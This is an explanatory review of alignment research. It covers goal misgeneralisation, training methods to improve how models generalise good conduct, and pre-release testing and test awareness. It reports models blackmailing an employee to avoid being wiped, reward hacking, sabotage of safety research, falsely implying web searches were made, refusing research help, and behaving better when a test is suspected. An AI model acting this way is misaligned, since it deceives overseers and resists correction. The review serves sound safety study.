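Hadshar (2023), in *A Review of the Evidence for Existential Risk from AI via Misaligned Power-Seeking*, judged the evidence for goal misgeneralisation to be speculative. All the examples she found were demonstrations, some with very crude differences between training and testing, and she found no case of real-world harm. Researchers could observe only what a system did, so they could not show that it had learned a goal. It was also often hard to tell a wrong goal from lost competence. For example, a program that learns to call tumours malignant when there is a ruler in the picture could be described either as competently pursuing the wrong goal, finding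 rulers, or as being bad at recognising cancer.

Later work comes closest to answering the last of these complaints. In Abdel Sadek and colleagues' games, agents with ordinary training scored well when the intended goal and the proxy coincided. They still scored well on the proxy when the two diverged, so they had kept their skill at getting through mazes.

Barzdukas, Peck and colleagues (2026) separated the two explanations in language models by keeping the questions identical in *Demonstrating Generalization Failures via Mixtures of Conditional Policies*. They first trained a small model, Gemma 3 1B, to answer as one of two characters, each about half the time. "Alice" answered questions labeled A correctly and refused questions labeled B. "Bob" did the reverse. They then used reinforcement learning to reward correct answers, training only on questions labeled A. Accuracy on those questions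 rose from 0.40 to 0.63, about what the original model had scored. On the same kind of questions labeled B, it fell from 0.40 to 0, because the model now almost always answered as Alice.

The same pattern appeared in a variant of the experiment in which each character gave the letter after the correct one instead of refusing. These wrong answers are closer to the competent pursuit of a wrong goal than refusals are, because they are hard to give reliably without knowing the correct letter.

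In another version, each question included a year. Training on 2025 questions improved the answers for 2025 but not for 2026 or 2027, and further training on 2026 questions still did not improve the answers for 2027. This is a problem for developers who plan to collect new feedback as conditions change, because retraining this model every year would appear to succeed each time without fixing its answers for the following year. The researchers deliberately built in these dispositions, so the experiments show that such failures are possible but not that ordinary training produces them.

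*Understanding Goal Generalisation in Sequential Reinforcement Learning* (Brown and Young, 2026) provides the best new evidence on whether systems learn goals at all. Brown and Young trained 108 agents to reach objects of particular shapes and colours in mazes, some with one goal and most with two goals in succession. They then offered each agent 276 pairs of objects, including a colour and shapes that none of the agents had seen. For each agent, a single score per object was enough to predict which of two objects the agent would reach more often in about 90 per cent of held-out pairs. The choices should have shown little order if the agents had simply stopped behaving coherently outside training.

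A goal from the first stage of training often kept some influence after the second stage rewarded a different one. Shape tended to matter more than colour, the opposite of what Langosco and colleagues saw when their agent preferred the yellow gem to the red line. It would be hard to predict which feature an agent will carry into a new setting.

An agent may consistently choose crosses without having anything that should be called a goal. This may not matter much in practice. Hadshar noted that a capable system that acts as if it had the wrong goal is misaligned in effect, whatever is going on inside it.

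Evidence from language models without planted characters is harder to interpret. *Measuring Reward Hacking and Reasoning-Answer Decoupling Under Position-Confounded Optimization* (2026) trained models on multiple-choice questions whose correct answer was always A, and the models learned to pursue that position instead of the correct answer. The result resembles CoinRun, but choosing A takes no skill, unlike running through a level, so it is weaker evidence about whether the models stayed competent. In *LLM Alignment–Utility Asymmetry under Semantic-Preserving Transformations*, Li, Sovrano and colleagues (2026) found that language models often kept most of their task performance on re-encoded inputs but gave far more harmful responses.

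Hadshar's first complaint still holds. These are all controlled experiments, most of them with small agents or deliberate constructions, and they give no estimate of how often deployed systems learn a wrong goal. The overlap with incompetence is now less reassuring than she found it. She reasoned that developers are unlikely to release a system whose wrong goal makes it perform badly, but the CoinRun agent performed well on every kind of level in its training, so a developer would have had no reason to hold it back until somebody thought of moving the coin.

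## Does training in good behaviour carry over to situations it did not cover?

Something like the moved coin happened to language models when developers gave them tools. In 2025, Anthropic tested models from across the industry as agents in fictional companies. In one scenario, a model handling the company's email learns that an employee named Kyle is about to wipe it and is having an affair. Models sometimes threatened to expose the affair unless Kyle called off the wipe. This is an example of agentic misalignment, in which a model with tools takes unethical actions to protect itself or its goals.

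Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026), in *Teaching Claude Why*, considered three explanations for this behaviour in Anthropic's Claude 4 models. Alignment training might have rewarded it by accident, skills training might have taught bad habits that spread, or alignment training might have left a gap that the model filled with what it had picked up in pretraining. They concluded that the gap was largely responsible. Nearly all of Claude 4's alignment training consisted of chat without tools, while its pretraining text included plenty of science fiction in which AI systems behave badly. On this account, the model treats the scenario as the opening of a dramatic story and continues it as such stories usually go. When the researchers gave the AI in one scenario a name other than Claude, Claude Sonnet 4 misbehaved considerably more often, which fits the idea that its good behaviour was partly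 tied to the Claude character.

They also found that misconduct kept falling during further reinforcement learning, even in a model without any of their improvements. This counts against the idea that alignment training was rewarding misconduct. It is weaker evidence about skills training, because the experiment used only tasks aimed at avoiding harm.

A simple change narrowed the gap somewhat. The researchers added tool descriptions and more varied background instructions to chat tasks in which a user makes a harmful request. The tools were no use for the request and the user's message stayed the same, but misconduct in the agentic tests fell somewhat faster.

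### Near-copies of the test

The obvious remedy is to train the model on the situations where it failed. Kutasov and colleagues trained copies of Claude Sonnet 4 on different data, then compared the copies' average misconduct across three honeypots. These are scenarios that tempt the model to misbehave, in this case by blackmailing someone, sabotaging research or framing someone for a crime.

| Extra training data | Size in tokens | Misconduct |
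|---|---|---|
| None | – | 22% |
| Near-copies of the honeypots, with good behaviour | 30 million | 15% |
| Near-copies, with good behaviour and good reasons | 30 million | 3% |
| A larger set of near-copies with good reasons | 85 million | 1% |
| Ethical advice to users | 3 million | 1% |

The first set of near-copies contained about 10,000 transcripts in which the assistant always resisted temptation, but training on them helped surprisingly little. To produce better transcripts, the researchers gave the model that wrote them an extra instruction, for example to oppose deception and leave final decisions to people, and deleted it before training. In the new transcripts, the assistant still resisted temptation and also discussed the ethics of the choice. In one, it considers altering performance data to save itself from an unfair comparison, notes that this would be falsifying records, and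 decides to object openly to the way people are making the comparison.

A transcript that shows only the right action fits many explanations, as the 1,000 hotel bookings did. The assistant may be honest, or it may have been too focused on its task to consider being dishonest. If the transcript also gives the assistant's reasons, that rules out some of these explanations.

The advice data was less like the test, because the user faces the dilemma and the assistant only gives advice. In one example, a security engineer at an electricity grid wants to let automated defences act on more of the network without human approval, because attacks are outpacing his analysts. The assistant declines to pick a threshold. It asks why an earlier automated response cut off 47,000 customers, suggests faster approval for measures that are easy to reverse, and says the people who run the grid should make the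 decision.

Training on three million tokens of such advice worked as well on the honeypots as training on 85 million tokens of near-copies, mostly because of the quality of the answers. Claude had rewritten each answer, as the last step in preparing the data, to fit its constitution more closely. Without that step, misconduct was 19 per cent, hardly better than with no extra training.

The model trained on the advice also had the lowest overall rate of misaligned behaviour in a broader automated assessment. Anthropic's released models show a similar pattern. Claude Sonnet 4.5, which was trained on near-copies, almost never blackmailed anyone, but in situations far from its training it misbehaved much more often than Claude Opus 4.5, which was not trained on them. The two models differ in other ways too, so the comparison is only suggestive, but it illustrates how training on near-copies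 can remove the symptom that would have alerted a developer while leaving most of the underlying problem in place.

Kutasov and colleagues do not claim that their methods would stop a model from learning to exploit a flawed reward. Most of their experiments used Anthropic's small and medium-sized models, and they do not fully understand why some of the methods work. Claude Opus 4.5 scored zero on the agentic misalignment tests, but they could not rule out that it would take catastrophic actions in some situation they had not tested.

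### Reading the reasons first

If models fall back on pretraining when alignment training leaves a gap, a developer could change what they fall back on. Kutasov and colleagues trained models on synthetic documents about Claude's constitution, written like ordinary pretraining text such as blog posts and podcast transcripts, and on fictional stories in which an AI behaves admirably. The stories did not focus on blackmail, and many were about ordinary difficult conversations. Training on a large set of these documents and stories cut the blackmail rate from 65 to 19 per cent.

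Training worked less well when the researchers turned each document into a chat-style question and answer. Models recalled the constitution less accurately and invented more of its content. The researchers suspect that models learn facts mainly from documents and learn how to use those facts from chat. But even after training on documents, the model did not fully adopt the values as its own. It gave different answers when asked what Claude thinks and what "you" think, and this difference persisted in Claude Opus 4.5.

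In *Model Spec Midtraining*, Li, Wichers and colleagues (2026) isolated the effect of the documents used in midtraining, a stage between pretraining and the later training on conversations. They trained two copies of a small Llama model, each on documents about a different specification. Both specifications described the same tastes in cheese, such as preferring cream cheese to Brie, but one attributed these tastes to a preference for affordable things and the other to a preference for American things. Both copies then trained on the same conversations about cheese.

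The cheese conversations were consistent with either value, so the documents determined which one the model learned. The first copy preferred cheaper options in art, transport and fashion, while the second took more pro-American positions on economic and cultural questions. The documents had a weaker effect without the conversations. This is some of the clearest evidence that the documents a model is trained on can determine how it generalises from the same feedback to new subjects.

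A preference for cheap art is a weak test of character, so Li and colleagues also used scenarios like the one with Kyle. Their documents discussed a specification about self-preservation. It explained, for example, how fear of being shut down can distort judgement, and drew on Buddhist ideas about impermanence. The conversations that followed were single exchanges without tools. Together, the documents and conversations reduced misconduct from 68 to 5 per cent in Qwen2.5-32B and from 54 to 7 per cent in Qwen3-32B. Without the documents, conversations that also showed the model's reasoning reduced it only to 48 and 14 per cent respectively.

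The documents may mostly reduce how many training conversations a model needs. With the documents, Qwen3-32B needed about a tenth as many conversations with reasoning to reach the same result. When the researchers supplied tens of thousands of these conversations, the model's misconduct was close to zero with or without the documents, so the test couldn't show whether the documents still made a difference.

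These Qwen models had already learned to act as assistants before they were trained on the documents. In an online discussion of *Model Spec Midtraining*, one of the researchers said that the method would normally be applied earlier, but that they had wanted to see whether it could improve finished models. A reader worried that a model trained this late, which already has some idea of itself, might take the documents as a description of what people want it to display, and only pretend to fit it.

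### Rules or explanations?

Developers disagree about how to write a specification. A long list of rules may cover more cases. Explanations may help a model work out what to do in cases the rules don't cover, but they may also be too vague to constrain it. Li and colleagues compared three versions of a specification, all with the same five core rules. The first stated little more than the rules. The second also explained the values behind each rule. The third split each rule into many more specific ones and was as long as the second.

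Explaining the rules and adding more specific ones both reduced misconduct. The difference between the two was clearest in policy misuse, Li and colleagues' term for a model reinterpreting its safety rules to justify a harmful action. Qwen2.5-32B did this in 20 per cent of cases with the rules alone, 12 per cent with the more specific rules and 2 per cent with the explained rules. For Qwen3-32B, the figures were 6, 2 and 0 per cent.

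The experiment supports explaining rules, but it doesn't support the stronger view that rules fail to generalise, because adding more rules also helped. A developer with room for both rules and explanations would probably do best to include both. Kutasov and colleagues similarly found that it was best to combine demonstrations of good behaviour with the principles behind it.

### When the effect faded

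An earlier experiment suggested that documents alone could strongly influence a model's behaviour. In *Alignment Pretraining*, Tice, Radmard and colleagues (2026) trained models with 6.9 billion parameters from scratch, varying only the text about AI in the training data. They created millions of synthetic documents in which an AI system faces a temptation and chooses well or badly, and added them to the training data, where they made up about 1 per cent of the text. They then had each model choose between two actions in 4,174 short scenarios.

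Adding documents about well-behaved AI systems to a model's training text improved its behaviour even in scenarios the documents did not cover, where the rate at which it chose the worse action fell from 40 per cent to 6 per cent. In scenarios the documents did cover, a model trained on ordinary web text chose the worse action 45 per cent of the time, close to the 50 per cent expected from guessing. Removing most discussion of AI from the training text reduced this to 31 per cent, and adding the documents about well-behaved systems reduced it to 9 per cent. Documents about badly behaved systems raised the rate from 45 to 51 per cent in the scenarios they covered but had no effect in the others.

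Tice and colleagues next gave their models standard chat training, which included some safety examples. When prompted to be helpful, honest and harmless, the model trained on text about well-behaved AI systems still chose badly 9 per cent of the time, compared with 34 per cent for the model trained on ordinary text. But they tested only choices between two written options. Their models were too weak to work as agents and had not been trained with reinforcement learning on reasoning tasks.

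In March 2026, OpenAI's *How far does alignment midtraining generalize?* extended the experiment to a model about the size of its o4-mini. The researchers trained one copy on 230,000 of the documents about well-behaved systems and another on the same number about badly behaved ones, and skipped this stage for a third. They then trained all three to reason using mathematics, code and similar questions. They left out safety training so that it could not obscure the effect of the documents.

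On the two-choice scenarios, the models ranked in the expected order, though their scores were much better and closer together than in the earlier study. That order did not hold in chat. Both models trained on the documents did at least as well as the model trained without them, and the model trained on documents about badly behaved systems did best on one test. The model trained on documents about good behaviour had a clear advantage only on a blackmail scenario. In agentic tests, which included tests for secretly breaking rules and cheating on impossible coding problems, the three models' average scores did not differ significantly.

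Two other studies found that lessons from documents can be fragile. Brazilek and Tidmarsh (2026), in *Alignment midtraining for animals*, used documents to teach a model compassion for animals and measured it with a 26-question test. The advantage disappeared after the model trained on 5,000 unrelated examples of following instructions. Google DeepMind's *Synthetic document finetuning for instilling positive traits* tried Anthropic's methods on Gemini 3 Flash. Training on chat examples improved behaviour on all four of its tests. Training on documents improved behaviour on most of them, but only after many weeks of failed attempts.

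### Why the results differ

The studies varied several things at once.

| Study | What the documents contained | Later training | Result far from the documents |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tice and colleagues | AI systems choosing well or badly | Chat, with some safety examples | Not tested beyond two-choice scenarios |
| OpenAI | The same | Reasoning, without safety training | Little or no effect |
| Li and colleagues | A specification and its reasons | Conversations that follow the specification | Large improvement |
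| Kutasov and colleagues | Claude's constitution, and stories | Chat, then training to avoid harm | Large improvement |
| Google DeepMind | Gemini showing good traits | Chat showing the same traits | Improvement on most tests |

The best-supported explanation is the presence of later alignment training, because Li and colleagues varied it within a single experiment. In their agentic tests, documents and conversations together worked far better than either alone. OpenAI's models were trained on documents but not on conversations that taught the same values, so on this explanation they should have shown little effect. Google DeepMind's failed attempts also fit, since its early models could list the traits they had read about before they reliably showed them in conversation. Knowledge of what a good assistant does seems to become useful once other training gets the model to act on it.

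The content of the documents could also matter. Tice and colleagues' documents describe what AI systems did in particular scenarios. Li and colleagues' documents explain principles, and those about Claude or Gemini attribute good behaviour to the model by name. OpenAI raised this possibility and suggested trying documents about a model's specification. It also found that training on documents about badly behaved systems improved behaviour on several chat tests, a hint that the documents' subject mattered more than whether the systems in them behaved well. Tice and colleagues saw something similar: after chat training, the model trained on documents about badly behaved systems made bad choices less often than the one trained on ordinary text. Perhaps training on any text about misconduct makes misconduct easier for a model to recognise, and later training then steers the model away from it.

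The effect of model size is harder to assess. OpenAI's model was more capable than Tice and colleagues' models and reasoned before answering, so it may have been able to identify the better option with less help. Its training on mathematics and code may also have overwritten what it had learned from the documents. Tice and colleagues report that the effect survived further harmless training in their small models, but that training was much less demanding than OpenAI's reasoning stage. Kutasov and colleagues found that the benefit of documents lasted through reinforcement learning, but their reinforcement learning was also aimed at avoiding harm.

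Much of the apparent conflict between Tice and colleagues and OpenAI is explained by how far their tests were from the training. Both found an effect on the kind of test they shared, but it disappeared on tests that only OpenAI ran. Distance can't be the whole explanation, though, because Li and colleagues found large improvements on agentic tests after training without tools.

A useful next experiment would give OpenAI's three models the same alignment conversations and test them again. If the copy that had read about good behaviour then did better as an agent, the lack of those conversations would be the likely cause of its earlier results. Otherwise, the documents or the reasoning training would be the more likely cause.

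Details of the training data may also cause some failures. Google DeepMind wanted its model to ask for clarification when a request was unclear, and wrote examples in which it did so. Each example was sensible, but there were so many that the model began asking for clarification about "What is 1+1?" Another set of examples contained no tool calls, and the model became worse at using tools. This could be mistaken for good behaviour in an agentic test, because the model might not send a threatening email only because it can no longer use the email tool.

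### How bad behaviour spreads

Training a model to behave badly on a narrow task can make it behave badly in unrelated situations, which researchers call emergent misalignment. In 2025, Betley and colleagues found that models trained to write insecure code began to misbehave in conversations that had nothing to do with code. Reward hacking can have the same effect. MacDiarmid and colleagues found that as models learned to exploit flawed coding tasks, they also began trying to sabotage safety research.

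A popular explanation is that pretraining teaches a model to write as many different characters, and later training selects among them. A simplified calculation shows how this could work. Suppose a model has a 99 per cent chance of writing as a careful assistant and a 1 per cent chance of writing as a malicious one. The careful character writes insecure code 1 per cent of the time and the malicious one 50 per cent. Training on an insecure program then multiplies the odds of the malicious character by 50, so two such programs raise its probability from 1 per cent to about 96 per cent. The malicious character also lies and gives dangerous advice, so the model would start doing those things too.

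This explanation fits several findings, though training does not literally calculate these odds. Wang and colleagues found patterns of internal activity that correspond to toxic characters, and strengthening those patterns increased misconduct across many tasks. Wichers and colleagues found that a bad habit spreads less if the training prompt asks for it. This fits the explanation because a careful character is also likely to write insecure code when asked, so the code is weaker evidence of malice.

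The reverse also seems to work. Kutasov and colleagues put an instruction to be ruthless before examples of exemplary behaviour during training, which reduced misconduct further. Behaving well despite such an instruction is strong evidence of good character.

### Can good behaviour spread the same way?

If bad behaviour in one field can spread to others, perhaps good behaviour can too. Jagadeesh, Arora and colleagues at OpenAI tested this in *Reinforcement Learning Towards Broadly and Persistently Beneficial Models* (June 2026). They wrote realistic conversations that called for 15 traits, such as truthfulness, fairness and openness to correction, in 12 fields including health, law and engineering. In one conversation, a director wants brighter lights on 620 warehouse robots before a VIP visit in 50 minutes. A good answer avoids updating the whole fleet's software just for appearances.

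They replaced 5 per cent of a model's usual reinforcement learning data with these conversations and rewarded the traits. A comparison model received only the usual data, with the same amount of computing power. The model with the new data did better on 44 of 53 other tests of safety and benefit, and its average score across all 53 was 9.1 percentage points higher. Thirty of the improvements and three of the declines were statistically significant.

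In one version, the new data covered only health. The model trained on it did better on 17 of 19 tests outside health, and 14 of the gains were significant. Its score for not cheating on impossible coding problems rose from 0.14 to 0.40, although none of the health conversations were about code. This result initially surprised Jagadeesh and colleagues. In another version, they removed health and science from the new data, and the model still improved on health tests.

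They checked several simpler explanations for the gains. Rewarding general helpfulness on the same conversations produced no significant gains on ten representative tests, so what was rewarded mattered more than the topics of the conversations. The trained model refused more often than the comparison model, in 23.9 per cent of safety test cases compared with 13.2 per cent, and in 2.7 per cent of everyday chats compared with 1.5 per cent. But among cases where neither model refused, the trained model still did better on 19 of 20 tests.

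Sixteen of the 53 tests used data from real ChatGPT use, so they are the best evidence about deployment. The model improved on 14 of these, by an average of 3.6 points. The average gain on the other 37 tests must therefore have been about 11.5 points. Good behaviour carried over to real requests, but the gain was about a third as large. One possible reason is that models behave better when they recognise a test, though real requests also differ in difficulty and subject.

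It is unclear whether good behaviour spreads as readily as bad. Jagadeesh and colleagues also trained models to give bad medical advice. This training lowered the score on general questions about goals and conduct by 0.46 in a model that had not yet had reinforcement learning. Good health training raised scores on those questions by only 0.04, but the comparison model already scored 0.94, so there was little room to improve. The two experiments also used different kinds of training.

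A model that had learned the beneficial traits lost only 0.07 on the same questions after training on bad medical advice, which looks like protection against emergent misalignment. The protection may come from reinforcement learning in general, because the comparison model had received none. Tice and colleagues looked for a similar effect from training on documents and did not find one.

Good conduct does not appear to be a single trait that training in one setting would improve in all others. Jagadeesh and colleagues compared scores on many safety tests across OpenAI's models from o3 to GPT-5.5 and found an average correlation of only about 0.11. That is more than chance would produce, and the strongest common factor accounted for 28 per cent of the variation. The tests therefore have something in common, but a model that does well on one may still do badly on another, as the three significant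 declines illustrate.

### How far from training were the tests?

These studies describe their tests as out of distribution. The tests do differ from the training in format, since giving advice in chat is very different from running a mailbox, but the subjects are often much closer. Kutasov and colleagues began writing their advice data by giving Claude a summary of the behaviour that worried them, namely a model willing to take extreme action to advance its interests. Li and colleagues' specification was about self-preservation, the motive their agentic tests appeal to. Jagadeesh and colleagues' training in truthfulness plainly overlaps with their tests of deception. They accept this, and hope that a few broad traits lie behind many kinds of good behaviour.

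This kind of transfer is still useful because developers can't write an example for every tool and every company. The experiments show that they don't need to, since good conduct learned in one format or field can appear in another. A sceptic might not have expected that after the Claude 4 failures.

Transfer is also easier in most of these tests because the right answer does not change with the setting. Blackmail is wrong whether an assistant is managing a mailbox or discussing ethics. The two settings may look very different, but λ in Ben-David and colleagues' bound is small because a single rule is right in both. The wholesaler's payment reminders are harder because whether a guessed amount is acceptable depends on whether a person will check the draft, so an assistant could pass every blackmail test and still get the reminders wrong.

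Situations can also differ from training because the model has gained new abilities. In the mailbox tests, the model uses tools it already knows how to use, and the researchers know which actions are harmful. None of these studies gave a model a substantial new ability after its alignment training and then tested whether its values extended to that ability. OpenAI's midtraining experiment came closest, since its models were trained on the documents first and learned to reason afterwards. By then, the values mostly had no effect, though those models had received no other alignment training.

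In *Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures*, Chen, Wen and Kirchner had AI agents search for ways to reduce ten known failures, such as deception and flattery. The agents could see their scores on several benchmarks for each failure, but not on a further benchmark kept hidden for testing. The best methods improved scores on the hidden benchmark for all ten failures and also worked on larger models. Optimising against a single benchmark did not generalise. In a later trial, Claude Sonnet 5 used about 2,400 examples to train an early version of Claude Opus 4.8, which then scored 65 per cent on a behavioural audit, compared with 72 per cent for the released model.

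This is quick progress, but only on failures that people already know how to measure. Chen and colleagues did not test whether the gains survive extensive reinforcement learning on other tasks, and they point out that their agents have nothing to optimise when a failure has no benchmark. The same limit applies to anything in the capability overhang that nobody has thought to test.

Developers are relying on this kind of generalisation anyway. OpenAI's revised Model Spec, for example, leaves models to use judgement where instructions do not cover a situation. Infobae's *ChatGPT ahora tiene su propio manual de ética y valores* (2026) describes an example in which a user who earlier said she wanted predictable hours wants help comparing job offers. The model may assume that this is still her preference, provided it states the assumption and lets her correct it. OpenAI is also exploring training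 methods that would help models understand the principles behind the Model Spec.

Mowshowitz notes that the new specification is still mostly rules of action, while Claude's constitution emphasizes character more. He also objects that many of its new examples are too obvious to show a model what to do in a hard case. The blackmail scenarios have a similar limitation, since hardly anyone thinks the model should threaten Kyle. Reasonable people could disagree, however, about when the wholesaler should stop negotiating over a faulty oven and send a final demand.

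## Can tests before release show how a model will behave in use?

Researchers used tests to measure how widely good conduct spread, and a developer deciding whether to release a model has little other evidence. But a model can pass every test and still misbehave in use. There may have been too few trials to catch a rare failure, the trials may have covered the wrong situations, or the model may have recognised them as tests and behaved differently. Running more of the same tests catches rarer failures, but it doesn't correct the choice of situations or stop the model from recognising the tests.

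### How much a clean record proves

Suppose the wholesaler's assistant handles 1,000 test invoices and never sends a message that it shouldn't. If its true failure rate is p and the trials are independent, the chance of a clean record is (1 − p)<sup>1,000</sup>. Statisticians usually treat a rate as ruled out if it would have produced such a record less than 5 per cent of the time. For n trials, the highest rate that survives satisfies (1 − p)<sup>n</sup> = 0.05, and for small p this gives

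p ≈ 3/n

because the natural logarithm of 20 is almost exactly 3. With no failures in n trials, 3/n is therefore a 95 per cent upper bound on the failure rate. For the 1,000 invoices, it is 0.3 per cent.

A developer who runs 100,000 trials without a failure gets an upper bound on the failure rate of 3 in 100,000, which allows up to 30,000 failures in a billion uses. Lowering that limit to 30 failures would take 100 million trials without a failure. The true rate may be far below the bound, and how much this uncertainty matters depends on the kind of failure. A developer might accept 30,000 clumsy payment reminders but not 30,000 payments to the wrong account.

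The rule also assumes that the trials are independent and that somebody notices every failure. If the 100,000 trials consist of 50 scenarios, each run 2,000 times, and the model always does the same thing in a given scenario, the developer has only 50 independent trials and a bound of about 6 per cent. If a grader catches only half of the failures, the bound doubles. Failures also go unnoticed in practice. In 2026, Anthropic searched about 141,000 transcripts for cases in which Claude had broken into real computer systems during security tests, and reported three incidents. In August, a fourth turned up in a set of relevant transcripts that the search had missed.

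### Replaying real conversations

Developers often choose test cases because they are hard. These cases show how a model behaves under stress, but not how often it will misbehave in ordinary use, where hard cases are rare. Williams, Sheahan and colleagues (2026) tried to forecast that rate for OpenAI's models in *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*.

Their method starts with real conversations between users and the model currently in service. The researchers pick user messages at random and delete everything that follows each one. The unreleased model then writes the next reply. An automated audit searches these replies for new kinds of misbehaviour, which the researchers add to their list of known ones. They then finalise the instructions for a grader, itself a language model, and use it to measure how often each kind occurs. These rates are the forecast. After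 release, the researchers run the same grader on real conversations with the new model and compare the resulting rates with the forecast.

The study covered about 1.3 million ChatGPT conversations from four releases in the GPT-5 series, between August 2025 and March 2026. It tracked 20 kinds of misbehaviour, such as hateful content and deceiving users about tool use. For comparison, Williams and colleagues used one of OpenAI's standard tests, a set of real prompts that had made earlier models misbehave.

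The simulation was better than the standard test at predicting whether a problem would become more or less common. Where the real rate changed by a factor of at least 1.5, the simulation got the direction right in 12 of 13 cases and the standard test in 7. Three of the standard test's six misses concerned extremist content. All four models failed on 0.0 per cent of those prompts, so the test could not predict any change, but the real rate rose from 0.1 to 2.0 per 100,000 replies when GPT-5.1 replaced GPT-5. The gap was narrower when smaller changes were included, with the simulation right in 20 of 27 cases and the standard test in 16.

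Forecasting the actual rates was harder. Predicted and actual rates had a correlation of 0.91 on a logarithmic scale, but some kinds of misbehaviour were hundreds of times as common as others, so a forecast could rank them well and still be several times too high or too low. The largest error for GPT-5.4 was on "calculator hacking", in which a model uses its web browser as a calculator but behaves as if it had searched. The simulation predicted 1.7 cases per 100,000 replies, and the real rate was 35.2, about 21 times as high.

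To find the cause, the researchers had GPT-5.4 answer messages from its own conversations after release. These requests matched real use, so any remaining error had to come from differences between the simulated environment and the real one. Those differences explained most of the largest errors. With a perfect copy of the environment, the largest error would have been about 2.5-fold. This is fairly encouraging because engineers can improve a simulated environment, and OpenAI has already fixed the difference it suspects was mainly responsible.

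Williams and colleagues had preregistered three hypotheses, the main one being that the simulation would beat a forecast that repeated the previous model's rates. The results did not support it (p = 0.66). The simulation was closer to the actual rate for 11 of the 20 kinds of misbehaviour, but no better on average. It was closer for 8 of the 11 kinds whose rate changed by a factor of at least 1.5, but for only 3 of the other 9. A developer doesn't know beforehand which rates will change that much, so she can't pick whichever forecast suits each case.

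The evidence that the simulation predicted rates better than the standard test is also weaker than the paper's title suggests. The forecasts the researchers filed before GPT-5.4's release did better than the standard test, but the margin could easily have been chance (p = 0.13). The researchers then improved the simulation and filed new forecasts after the release, before anyone on the team had looked at the outcomes. The final comparison gave p = 0.047, but it included corrections made after the outcomes were known, so Williams and colleagues do not treat it as confirmation.

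The third hypothesis was that GPT-5.4 would show no common new kind of misbehaviour in use, and the audit after release found none. With about 700,000 replies, the 3/n rule gives an upper bound of roughly 0.4 per 100,000 if the audit detects every case. But the researchers assumed that it would reliably notice a new problem only if the problem appeared at least ten times, and they allowed for up to ten new problems. These assumptions raised the bound to 2.9 per 100,000, or more than 28,000 cases in a billion replies.

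Outsiders can use a weaker version of the method. When Williams and colleagues replayed WildChat, a public collection of conversations from 2023 and 2024, their predictions of which of two models would do better were right about 64 per cent of the time. Their estimated rates were off by a factor of 2.4 on average, compared with 1.75 when they used recent private conversations.

### Uses that do not exist yet

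Replayed conversations contain requests that people made to an older model, and people mostly ask for what they think a model can do. The office manager asked the wholesaler's assistant for drafts when it could only write drafts. Replaying her old conversations would show how well a new model words a reminder, but they contain no request to settle the dispute over the faulty oven and refund the customer.

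Suppose a simulation correctly predicts 10 failures per 100,000 requests for every existing use. After release, 2 per cent of requests are of a new kind that the old model couldn't handle, and the new model fails on 1 in 100 of them. The overall rate is then about 30 per 100,000, three times the forecast, even though the simulation was right about every existing use. Releasing the model changed the deployment distribution, which can change again months later if users discover a prompting technique that brings out another ability.

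Williams and colleagues warn that their results are not evidence of robustness to sudden changes in what models can do. Their sample also left out enterprise accounts, conversations with file attachments, and requests from software built on OpenAI's models, so it largely missed even existing uses like the wholesaler's mailbox.

Tests before release can also miss very rare failures. A simulation of 1 million conversations has only about a 10 per cent chance of including a failure that happens once in 10 million. Developers could replay a larger share of risky conversations and then adjust the estimated failure rate to account for this, but that doesn't help with uses that appear in no past conversation.

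Agents are harder to simulate than chatbots because their tools change things outside the conversation. Recreating every file and website as it was is often impossible, and connecting an unreleased model to live systems could cause the harm the test is meant to predict. Williams and colleagues therefore had another language model make up what each tool would have returned. They tried this on about 120,000 coding sessions by OpenAI's own staff. A language model acting as judge then compared a real continuation with a simulated one and had to pick the real one. At first it wrongly picked the simulated one only 11.6 per cent of the time. This rose to 49.5 per cent, almost the same as guessing, when the simulator could consult the original session, a copy of the code, a database of earlier tool results and read-only network services.

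The original session is less useful when the new model acts very differently from the old one, as a model with a new ability is especially likely to do.

### When a model recognises the test

One advantage of replayed conversations is that they look real. Williams and colleagues gave transcripts to a separate copy of GPT-5.2 and asked whether each came from a test or from ordinary use. It labelled at least 98.9 per cent of the transcripts in every group of conventional tests as tests, but only 5.4 per cent of real conversations. The format often revealed the test, such as an exam-style question or a request for a file called "solution.py". On this measure and two others, the rates for simulated deployments were within a factor of 2.6 of those for real use.

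A model that can recognise a test when asked may not consider whether it is in one unprompted. In alignment tests, GPT-5.2 mentioned in its reasoning, without prompting, that it might be in a test in between 1.2 and 26.8 per cent of samples, depending on the group of tests. The rate in real conversations was 0.018 per cent.

Suppose a model misbehaves in 10 per cent of the situations it takes to be real and in none that it takes to be tests. If it recognises 99 per cent of tests, its failure rate in testing is 0.1 per cent. If it mistakes 5 per cent of real situations for tests, its failure rate in use is 9.5 per cent, or 95 times as high. More tests of the same kind would only help the developer estimate the 0.1 per cent rate more precisely.

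This calculation assumes that a model behaves completely differently when it suspects a test. Suspicion may change nothing, and then the test is still informative. According to Upstox, Anthropic found a "moderate effect" in Claude Opus 4.6, which generally complied better with safety expectations when it suspected a test. Anthropic did not think this hid important problems, partly because it had also studied the model's internal activity and its behaviour in pilot deployments. A developer with only test scores would have had less reason to be confident.

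Whether better design can keep models from suspecting a test depends on which clues reveal it. In *UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study*, Souly, Kirk and colleagues (2026) separated clues in the environment, such as implausible tool results, from clues in the task itself. They placed four models in a simulated AI company and gave them chances to sabotage safety research. A language model simulated the users and tools in a close imitation of Claude Code, Anthropic's coding assistant.

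AISI first tested its simulated environment on ordinary coding tasks taken from colleagues' real sessions. Models had to say which of two transcripts was the test. Most did worse than chance, and the best, a pre-release version of Claude Opus 4.5, was right 62 per cent of the time, so the environment was fairly convincing. Models identified the sabotage scenarios much more easily, often citing their high stakes and sensitive subjects. When nobody asked about testing, the pre-release Opus 4.5 mentioned that it might be in a test in 12.7 per cent of cases without reasoning and 17.1 per cent with it. For Claude Sonnet 4.5, the figures were 26.5 and 36.3 per cent. GPT-5 never mentioned it, but AISI could not see that model's full reasoning.

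Souly and colleagues found no confirmed sabotage. An automated grader flagged a few cases, but human reviewers checked a sample and judged all of those to be false alarms. This is some evidence that the models would not sabotage research, but like a failed attempt to elicit an ability, it does not rule the behaviour out, because a model might sabotage research only when it is confident that nobody will catch it. The two newer Claude models also often refused to help with the research, and a refusal does not show what a model would do if it agreed.

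Souly and colleagues argue that when the task itself makes a model suspect it is being tested, the test can still represent the model's behaviour, because the same task would make it just as suspicious in real use. But the model would then be treating a real situation as a test.

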